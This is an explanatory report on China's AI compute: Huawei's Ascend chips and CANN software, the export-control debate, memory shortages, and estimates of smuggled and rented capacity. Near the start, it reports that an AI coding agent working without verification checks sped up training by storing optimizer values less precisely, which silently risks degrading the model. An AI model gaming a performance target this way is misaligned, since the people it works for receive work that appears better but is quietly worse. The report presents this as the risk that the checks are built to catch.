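He and colleagues also trained the 1-billion-parameter model on two H100s, which allows a rare comparison between CUDA and CANN. With the standard frameworks, MFU was 48.5 percent on the H100s and 40.2 percent on the Ascends. With AI-written code it was 50.8 and 46.4 percent, so the gap shrank from 8.3 points to 4.4. The agent helped Ascend more, probably because its standard framework had left more room for improvement. This is only one small model on two chips of each kind, and it involves almost none of the communication that makes large training runs difficult.

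The speedup also must not make the trained model worse. After the long run, the final training error of the 1-billion-parameter model was almost identical with the two frameworks, at 1.3227 and 1.3226. Its average score on eight benchmarks was 0.7 points lower with the AI-written code. Some individual scores differed more, with one reasoning test 4.7 points lower and a coding test 3.5 points higher. These differences may just be noise, but a laboratory would want to know whether they are before starting a training run that lasts months.

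In a test on H100s without ForgeTrain's checks, the AI agent sped up training by storing the optimizer's numbers less precisely, which can harm the model. An agent can therefore introduce the kind of silent numerical error that makes a young software stack risky. ForgeTrain needs a trusted framework to compare against, and people had to build one for Ascend first.

Nobody has yet shown that this works for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, or that engineers can maintain the resulting code. Even so, it could speed up Huawei's progress without requiring a large community. On the H100, the agent needed about ten hours to beat the standard framework for one model, and two or three more days to reach its best result. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 wrote the code for the 130-million-parameter model's long run on Ascend, so the approach doesn't depend on access to American AI.

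### The case for selling Nvidia chips to China

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, was the best-known advocate of selling chips to China. He called the collapse of Nvidia's market share there a "horrible outcome" for the United States because it breaks Chinese developers' dependence on CUDA, according to The Next Web. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". The billions Nvidia stood to earn from those sales don't make his argument wrong.

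A Chinese laboratory that can't buy Nvidia chips has to buy more of Huawei's Ascend chips, which gives Huawei more money to spend on CANN. The laboratory's engineers also have to find CANN's bugs and write kernels for it, and other laboratories can use the results. On this view, the export controls led China's best AI engineers to focus on improving CANN, which Huawei could hardly have paid them to do.

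The partnership between DeepSeek and Huawei fits this account well. Shan and Patel argue that the two companies needed each other because DeepSeek had models but couldn't buy enough computing power, while Huawei had chips but no frontier laboratory to prove them. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's stack by 2028, or even 2027. DeepSeek presented the September release as a step towards an "independent, self-controlled" software ecosystem, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools*, though a Chinese company has political reasons to describe its work that way.

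The Next Web reports that Huawei also expected its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026.

The Trump administration accepted part of this reasoning. When it relaxed the rules for Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (quoted in Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

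Chinese dependence on CUDA gives the United States bargaining power only if the United States might one day cut off the supply, but that possibility also gives China a good reason to prepare. In September 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, complained of suppliers who agree to sell a chip one day and refuse the next, and said that a slightly less advanced chip of one's own was better than constant uncertainty, according to Mint. A licence that Washington can withdraw doesn't remove that uncertainty, so new sales may do little to slow Huawei's customers down.

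### The case against selling

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations after the H200 decision, Chris McGuire replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to be a serious rival. Even with assumptions he considers very generous to Huawei, he estimates that its 2025 output equalled about 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power, and that the share will fall to 2 percent in 2027. He argues that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

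McGuire relies partly on the doubtful claim that an Ascend 910C has 60 percent of an H100's performance, but his argument doesn't depend on that figure because it is mainly about the number of chips.

The two sides disagree partly because McGuire counts the computing power that a sale adds now, while Huang worries about which software Chinese developers will use in ten years. In the invented example at the start of this reference, better software raised the useful output of Chinese chips from the equivalent of 12,500 fully used H100s to 20,000, a gain of 7,500. At 40 percent utilization, 18,750 new H100s would add the same amount. So even if selling chips prevented that entire software improvement, any sale larger than 18,750 H100s would still leave Chinese laboratories with more computing power in the short run.

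Larger sales are justified only if their long-term effects are big. They would have to slow Huawei's chip production as well as its software, or keep Chinese developers on CUDA long enough for the United States to benefit. If Chinese laboratories bought a million H200s and kept supporting Huawei, the United States would have achieved neither aim.

### What happened when the United States allowed sales

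Beijing refused to let companies import Nvidia's weakened H20. McGuire thought this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get access to a better chip, because Chinese companies were so short of computing power that any American chip would help.

The United States then approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But by November 2026, around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to the Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If all ten approved companies got that many, the total would be 100,000, or about 3 percent of the 3 million in McGuire's scenario.

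Beijing gave up a lot of computing power by doing this. An Ascend 950 has about half an H200's peak 8-bit rate, so the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026 would match about 540,000 H200s. The chips waiting in Hong Kong therefore had more peak capacity than a year's production of Huawei's newest line.

Nvidia stopped shipping these chips in November. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing's restrictions may not have been the only cause, since the announcement came the day after Washington tightened the rules on remote access and a week after Huang left. But The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University said China had already been refusing most deliveries.

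These events count against McGuire's view of the H20 refusal, though they don't disprove it. Beijing may have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Nvidia had asked permission to sell. It may also have wanted to give its largest companies enough H200s for their hardest training runs while keeping the rest of the market for Huawei. Financial Express reports that Beijing was restricting imports to encourage companies to use domestic processors.

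Chinese companies still want Nvidia chips. When the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The article also mentions a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. China's Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures against the remote-access rule, so the government seems to object to Nvidia chips mainly when they displace Chinese ones at home.

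The controls probably sped up Huawei's software, because laboratories had little reason to work on CANN when they could buy as many Nvidia chips as they wanted. It's much harder to say by how much, because Huawei needed its own software anyway after the United States blacklisted it in 2019, three years before the first chip rule, and Chinese authorities reportedly pushed DeepSeek to train R2 on Ascend.

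Huang's policy conclusion has held up less well than his account of the past. By 2026, offering to sell chips no longer brought Chinese developers back to CUDA on a large scale, because Beijing decided how many chips could enter. Better Chinese software makes it easier for Beijing to limit imports. If Ascend chips still couldn't serve a large model properly, turning away 600,000 H200s would have hurt Chinese companies far more. Each improvement in CANN therefore reduces what the United States can get in return for relaxing its controls, even if China remains short of chips.

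### How much of the Chinese market Nvidia still has

Published estimates of Nvidia's market share in China range from almost nothing to about a third. They appear to count different things, and the reports often leave out the details needed to compare them.

| Estimate | Reported by | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia: effectively zero | The Next Web | Around May 2026 | AI accelerators, with no unit given |
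| Nvidia: 34%; Huawei: 28% | Lupa.cz, citing IDC | Not given | Market share, in chips or revenue |
| Huawei: 62%; Cambricon: 14% | The Next Web, citing Morgan Stanley | 2026 forecast | China's "domestic" accelerator market |
| All Chinese companies: under 50%, rising to 86% | Mint, citing Morgan Stanley | 2025 and 2030 | A market worth $67 billion in 2030 |

The near-zero figure makes sense for Nvidia's legal sales of new chips when the H20 was unwelcome in China and few H200s had arrived, but it was out of date by the autumn. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Huawei's expected $12 billion for the year averages $3 billion a quarter, so Nvidia's sales were about 80 percent of Huawei's quarterly average. With no further shipments planned, Nvidia's share of new legal sales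 should now fall back towards zero.

IDC, a market research firm, puts Nvidia's share at 34 percent, according to Lupa.cz. If the figure covers a whole year or includes chips that arrived through other countries, it could be right even though Nvidia's direct sales had stopped for part of the period. Nvidia's share would also be larger if measured by revenue rather than by number of chips, because its chips cost more.

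IDC's 28 percent share for Huawei is also hard to reconcile with Morgan Stanley's 62 percent. If Morgan Stanley counted only Chinese suppliers, removing Nvidia from IDC's total raises Huawei's share to 28 ÷ 66, or about 42 percent, which is still 20 points lower. Morgan Stanley's figure is a forecast for 2026, while IDC's may describe an earlier period in which Huawei sold less.

All of these estimates seem to describe sales over some period, but how much a developer relies on CUDA depends on the chips it already uses. An H100 from 2023 still runs CUDA in 2026, as does an Nvidia chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia. A laboratory could buy only Ascends this year and still do most of its training on Nvidia chips.

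## Why better software does not relieve the shortage of chips

In September 2026, Huawei's Eric Xu said the company couldn't make enough AI chips even for customers in China and had no plans for a full expansion abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. CANN had improved a great deal by then, but better software only gets more work out of existing chips. The number of chips depends on how many Chinese factories can make, how many of those work, and how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) Huawei can get for them.

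### Printing chips with older machines

Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry, now makes most of them. The most advanced foundries print the finest parts of a chip with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC uses an older generation of machines and prints a single layer in several passes to get finer lines. The extra passes slow production and raise its cost.

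Even then, SMIC can't fit as many transistors into the same area as the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. In its 2026 study of Huawei's roadmap, Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC fits about 224 million into that area for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own EUV machines until after 2030, and expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's until then.

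Huawei can't legally have TSMC make the chips instead, because the foundry rule requires a licence. But *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and that this stock carried it through 2024 and 2025.

### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

A designer can make up for lower density with a larger die, but larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random across the silicon, the yield (the share of dies that work) is roughly

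Yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor. If 70 percent of those dies work, only 12 percent of 800 mm² dies made on the same process would. The same formula gives 18 percent for the 665 mm² dies in an Ascend 910C and 35 percent for the 400 mm² dies in an Ascend 950.

Huawei's 910C and Ascend 950 each use two dies, but the 950's are smaller. Ignoring the edges, a standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 106 of the 910C's dies or 177 of the 950's. After defects, that leaves enough for about nine 910Cs or 31 Ascend 950s. By Epoch AI's conversion, a 910C is worth nearly 0.8 H100e and a 950 only 0.5, but the wafer of 950s still delivers about twice as much computing power. The 70 percent yield is an assumption, but the calculation shows why Huawei might choose a newer chip with lower peak performance than its predecessor.

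### The shortage of memory

HBM is probably the tightest limit. The United States announced its control on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China between those dates. In total, China obtained about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Chinese-made HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. They thought Huawei could produce more than 5 million if it had enough memory for every die that China's advanced factories could make. They were arguing for stricter controls, and the higher figure assumes that those factories would give all their capacity to Ascend. Even so, the gap between the figures suggests that memory was limiting Huawei's production far more than SMIC's capacity was. A year later,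 Tom's Hardware blamed SMIC's slow expansion for the shortage of Ascend chips, so both may now be limiting production.

The main Chinese supplier is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which is preparing to make HBM3E, an advanced generation of HBM. Only 20 to 30 percent of its chips are usable, compared with about 70 percent at South Korea's SK Hynix, according to *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report in The Standard. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's yield, it would get roughly two to three and a half times as much usable memory from the same wafers. CXMT is going ahead anyway because Chinese chip designers can't get enough HBM, and foreign HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price.

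Huawei found a partial way around the shortage with the Ascend 950PR. Huawei describes the chip's memory as proprietary HBM, but Epoch AI infers from its low bandwidth and a purported photograph of the chip that it is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper memory that CXMT already makes in volume. Patel and colleagues had considered LPDDR unsuitable for serving leading models at scale, but Huawei uses the 950PR's memory mainly for prefill.

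| Limit | Why Huawei can't easily get past it | Control that acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | SMIC has no EUV machines | Chip-making equipment |
| Number of working dies | Yields are low and TSMC is closed to Huawei | Equipment and foundry rules |
| HBM | Foreign suppliers can't sell it to China, and CXMT's yields are low | HBM rule and, in part, equipment rules |
| Packaging | Combining more dies in one chip gives more chances of failure | Few controls |

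### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates production from the number of chips each source of memory could support. It starts with the 13 million foreign stacks, assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei, and counts 16 gigabytes per stack, for a total of 166 million gigabytes. It then subtracts the memory Huawei used for about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, allowing for a packaging yield of 80 percent. The remainder is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. HBM smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000, bringing the total to 430,000.

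| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The last column divides Epoch AI's total among the chips according to their peak performance. Chips with foreign HBM account for about 43 percent of the computing power, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

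Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, or 23 million H100e, by the same study's median estimate. Huawei's output in H100e is therefore 3.8 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent using the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each has nearly seven times the peak performance.

The smuggling estimate is the weakest part. Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors and calls it highly speculative. Still, the total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. An earlier Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to double its output is a weaker check on new production because the projections included dies already in inventory, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

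The estimate for Chinese HBM also depends heavily on assumptions about timing. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reached its planned HBM capacity only at the end of the year and that a chip is finished five months after work starts on its memory wafer. These assumptions cut the estimated number of chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four. Without them, Huawei's share would be about 5.4 percent.

News since then suggests the estimate may instead be too high. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. It found no confirmed production at XMC, a smaller firm that Epoch AI had also counted. If the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM don't arrive this year, Huawei's share falls to 3.3 percent.

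### How much of the gap software could close

The 3.8 percent share compares peak performance. If Ascend chips run at 25 percent MFU and Nvidia's at 40 percent, as in the invented example at the start of this reference, Huawei's share of useful output is lower:

3.8% × 25 ÷ 40 = 2.4%

Software as good as Nvidia's would bring the share back to 3.8 percent. Utilization cannot exceed 100 percent, so even perfect use of every Ascend chip would raise the share to only 9.5 percent if Nvidia's customers stayed at 40 percent utilization. If the share started at 6 percent, the top of Epoch AI's range, perfect use would raise it to 15 percent.

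Raising utilization from 25 to 40 percent still adds as much useful output for Huawei as 900,000 more Ascend chips running at 25 percent, without using any more HBM. Software may well be the cheapest way for Huawei to add capacity in 2026. But mature software multiplies useful output by only 1.6, and Huawei would need 26 times its current output to match Nvidia's.

Serving can gain more from software. Epoch AI cites a test in which one Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving framework and 9,228 with another. A laboratory with a poor serving framework could gain far more than 60 percent by replacing it. Memory bandwidth is also a better measure than arithmetic for decode, and by that measure Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 5 to 6 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei would still be far behind, and Nvidia's customers can improve their serving software too.

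This comparison doesn't show how a Chinese laboratory compares with an American rival, however, because Nvidia's 23 million H100e are spread across the world and some American laboratories also use other chips, such as Google's. Comparing individual data centres gives a better idea of what a single laboratory can use. Huawei has installed many of its newest chips at a data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. The site has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American data centre, according to the Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times.

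Huawei also makes enough chips for individual large training runs. Excluding the 950PR, which suits prefill better than training, its 2026 output is about 500,000 H100e. A laboratory with a tenth of that output, running at 30 percent MFU, would need about eight days to do as much arithmetic as Meituan used to pretrain LongCat-2.0. The shortage therefore has less effect on individual large training runs than on how many models China can develop at once, how many experiments its researchers can run and how many users it can serve.

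### The forecast to 2030

Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM production to grow quickly, but Nvidia's output will grow too. The forecast uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

| Scenario | Huawei's output in H100e | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | About 0.12 million | About 0.5% |
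| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, with very fast growth in Chinese memory | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. The 2030 scenario is a rough calculation that assumes an 18-fold increase in HBM wafers from the end of 2026 and a chip whose specifications were not yet available. Nvidia would still be well ahead even if its production stopped growing in 2028.

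Between 2026 and 2028, the gap in computing power between Nvidia and Huawei comes to depend less on memory supply and more on the chips themselves. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as China supplies to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, it has 11 times as much memory and gets 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. More Chinese memory would therefore help less than it seems unless Huawei's chips also improve.

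In September 2026, Huawei brought the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, according to the Reuters report in Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. At 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the 960DT roughly matches the H100, which first shipped in 2022. Tom's Hardware lists 7,200 trillion for the Ascend 980, due in 2029. That is about 40 percent of the 17,500 trillion it lists for Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chip.

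The 960DT won't ease the memory shortage. It has twice the computing power of a 950DT but needs 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), three times as much as the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026. If the supply of HBM is fixed, switching to the 960DT would reduce Huawei's total computing power by a third, though each 960DT would be better for large models.

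### Why the gap could be smaller than it looks

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting many more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, any two of which can exchange data at full speed. Traffic leaving the rack slows to about a ninth of that speed, so Nvidia's software keeps the heaviest communication inside the rack where possible. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 chips, but it can't give every pair a full-speed connection. Its chips sit in racks of 64, with 16 racks to a pod and eight pods in the whole system, and distant chips have to share links.

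Software matters more in a system like this because it decides which chips need to exchange data. Mixture-of-experts models may suit such a system well. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves less work for each chip, and Huawei reports that 96 percent of the messages in this kind of workload are only two bytes long, so the bandwidth of each link matters less. But Huawei hasn't published how much data can cross the whole system at once, which outsiders would need to know to judge the system.

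Huawei said in September that communication can take more than 40 percent of training time in conventional systems, according to Boursorama. If it takes 40 percent and faster links remove all of it, training runs 1.67 times as fast. That is about the same gain as raising MFU from 25 to 40 percent, and the two gains overlap, since MFU already reflects time lost to communication. Large connected systems could help Huawei match Nvidia's utilization, but they can't make up for a 26-fold difference in output.

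Cheap power makes this approach more practical in China. In InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*, Wang Shen of the research firm Omdia attributes Huawei's strategy to its strength in networking and China's advantages in power supply. A data centre with plenty of electricity can accept chips that use more of it for the same work. A Chinese company can therefore use every Ascend chip it can buy, though an American company short of power might not want them even if it could get them. But plentiful power doesn't help SMIC or CXMT make more chips.

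Packaging could raise the performance of each chip. Chinese firms have decades of experience assembling chips, and export controls don't cover many of the machines needed to stack them. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding. It reports that its first phone chip made this way has 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre. Large AI chips are much harder to stack because both dies have to work and larger dies are more likely to have defects. At Epoch AI's example yields, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, but fewer than 2 percent of stacks of 800 mm² dies would. Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030, and Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser dies by 2028.

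Chinese HBM could grow faster than Epoch AI expects. CXMT made a profit of about $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and is building new factories, including a Shanghai plant for packaging HBM, according to Tom's Hardware. Higher yields would also increase output without new factories. But CXMT's main business has a gross margin of about 85 percent, so moving lines from ordinary memory to HBM would sacrifice a lot of profit while HBM yields are so low. Sky News Arabia's *هواوي تكشف عن شريحة ذاكرة جديدة لمنافسة عمالقة الـ AI* reports that Huawei also has an HBM design with twice the data connection density of the Korean products now in mass production, but that it isn't clear how far development has got.

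Epoch AI's comparison also leaves out every Chinese chipmaker except Huawei. Elsewhere in the study, it estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of China's domestic AI computing production. At that share, all Chinese chipmakers together would produce 1.1 million H100e, or 4.8 percent of Nvidia's output. If Huawei's share is closer to the 62 percent in Morgan Stanley's market forecast, they would produce about 6.2 percent. Companies such as Cambricon and Alibaba also need memory, so some of their growth would come at Huawei's expense. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as these companies expand.

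All of these could narrow the gap, and several could happen together. But most are improvements in hardware or manufacturing, and CANN could become as good as CUDA without any of them happening.

### Signs of shortage in late 2026

Huawei had sold out of the Ascend 910C by late August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). In September, it was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for an Ascend 950DT card, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier, according to *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026). Cambricon and two smaller rivals also raised their prices. Epoch AI had assumed that the 950DT cost about $20,000, at which price Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much peak 4-bit arithmetic per dollar. At the new price, the B300 offers more than six times as much.

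*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that, by November, Huawei was telling some customers to find their own HBM. This is strong evidence that memory is the bottleneck, since a company with enough memory would have little reason to do that.

Users noticed the shortage in November, when DeepSeek, citing insufficient computing capacity, stopped letting them resume long conversations that had been inactive for more than a week (TechNode, *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints*, 2026). It also capped each prompt at about 40,000 characters. Some free users reached a daily limit in less than two hours, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*.

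Moonshot AI, another leading Chinese laboratory, had similar trouble. It suspended new subscriptions soon after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July, and in October it apologized for limiting use of an updated version, according to the Hindustan Times. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that a lack of computing power had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year.

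Usage limits don't prove that a company has few chips, because demand can also rise faster than planned. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 33.6 trillion tokens in one week of October, up from 7.2 trillion in a week around the start of August, according to CNews' *DeepSeek не хватает мощностей* (2026). DeepSeek was also moving computing power from its chatbot to training.

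DeepSeek had some of the best Ascend software of any laboratory, but it still had to turn users away. Better software may even have added to the demand, since a model that costs less to serve attracts more use. DeepSeek will still need chips to fill the one-gigawatt data centre it plans to build in Inner Mongolia, part of which could open in late 2027 or early 2028.

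## How estimates of China's compute should change

In April 2026, the most detailed public count put the AI computing power available to Chinese companies at about 2.8 million H100e. Analysts build such totals from the peak performance of chips, so a better version of CANN wouldn't change them. It would let the Chinese-made chips do more useful work, but it wouldn't affect the Nvidia chips in the total, which already run CUDA. An analyst adjusting an estimate for software therefore has to know how much of the computing power comes from each kind of chip.

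### Four sources of computing power

Chinese companies buy some foreign chips legally, mostly from Nvidia. They also use smuggled Nvidia chips, chips designed in China, and chips rented in data centres abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates the compute from each source separately.

| Source | Median estimate, H100e | 90% range | Share of total |
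|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. For domestic chips, ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's counts of about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which together equal 701,000 H100e. It also adds chips from nine smaller makers, including Cambricon and Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head.

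Counting dies instead of finished chips gives a higher figure for Huawei. In April 2025, Heim estimated in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that the roughly 3 million dies Huawei had obtained from TSMC were equivalent to about 1 million H100s. The finished chips in ChinaTalk's count contain only about 1.9 million dies. Dies can't run a model until they are packaged with memory, so the number of finished chips is a better guide to what China can use now.

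### Smuggled chips

Later estimates of chip smuggling build on one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk used that median for 2024 and added 312,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) for 2025.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median, 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One of its two methods starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing outside China, which total nearly 300,000 H100e. Two alleged schemes account for about nine-tenths of that total, and courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations. Epoch AI lowers the total to account for possible errors in the allegations, then raises it to account for undetected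 smuggling.

The weak point is the scaling from detected smuggling to total smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling, with a median of 25 percent. For the same number of detected chips, a 10 percent detection rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80 percent rate.

The other approach starts with journalists' counts of sellers of banned chips inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 from the missing chips. The two ranges overlap heavily, but both are so wide that the overlap is only mild support for the estimates.

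Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is 23 percent higher than ChinaTalk's by number but 47 percent higher in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. Using Epoch AI's figure instead of ChinaTalk's would raise the total from 2.8 million to about 3.05 million.

Trade records provide some independent evidence of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though it can't show which chips they were.

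### Rented capacity

Estimates of rented capacity differ by more than a factor of ten. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e.

King's upper bound is the amount of compute that Chinese companies could rent if nobody else wanted it. She starts with the chips sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, which total about 20 million H100e. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million. She then subtracts the capacity that American frontier laboratories use, which leaves about 11 million, and further adjustments bring the figure down to 9 million. Her lower bound adds up the rentals that journalists have reported. She thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower bound if those reports are accurate.

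In one such deal, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At 2.5 H100e per chip, that is 37,500 H100e, so about 18 deals of this size would reach King's lower bound.

ChinaTalk's median of about 1 million comes from a simulation that assigns a range to each known cluster and adds a multiplier for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty is a cluster that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

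Chinese companies appear able to use rented chips for large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In April, ChinaTalk doubted that such training was possible because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but that delay should matter little because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre. By November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* treated rented clusters as particularly useful for training. It estimated that they supplied about a fifth of all Chinese compute but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100e.

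### Why Epoch AI's share for China is only 5 percent

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e would be about 14 percent of the 20 million sold worldwide. But the two estimates agree quite well when they cover the same chips.

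Epoch AI counts only chips that Chinese companies own, so it leaves out rented chips. It also leaves out smuggled chips and chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei. In ChinaTalk's figures, legal imports and Huawei's chips total 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8 percent of 20 million. Adding chips from smaller Chinese chipmakers brings the total to 1.37 million, and adding smuggled chips brings it to 1.82 million. Rented capacity makes up the rest of ChinaTalk's total.

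Other methods give shares in between. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that about 10 percent of the AI computing power produced since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips made there. Chinese import records can include smuggled goods, as the Malaysian figures suggest, so this estimate may include chips missing from the ownership data. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 census of individual clusters, China had 15 percent of the recorded performance, but the census could include only known clusters.

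Estimates of China's compute also depend on their date. By October 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's total at 4.6 million H100e, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). ChinaTalk's November estimate implies a higher total of about 6 million, if 1.2 million H100e is all of China's rented capacity and makes up a fifth of the supply.

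### Does counting the work instead of the chips confirm the total?

Nick Corvino's companion article in ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, also arrives at 2.8 million H100e. Corvino estimates the number of chips needed from the work that Chinese AI systems do.

He estimates that chatbots, business customers, video generation, surveillance and other services need 237,000 H100e running continuously. Because he assumes that serving chips are busy 55 percent of the time, those services require 431,000 H100e. He estimates that training needs another 128,000, based on DeepSeek's published figure for its V3 model and guesses about how many models other developers train. The total is about 558,000.

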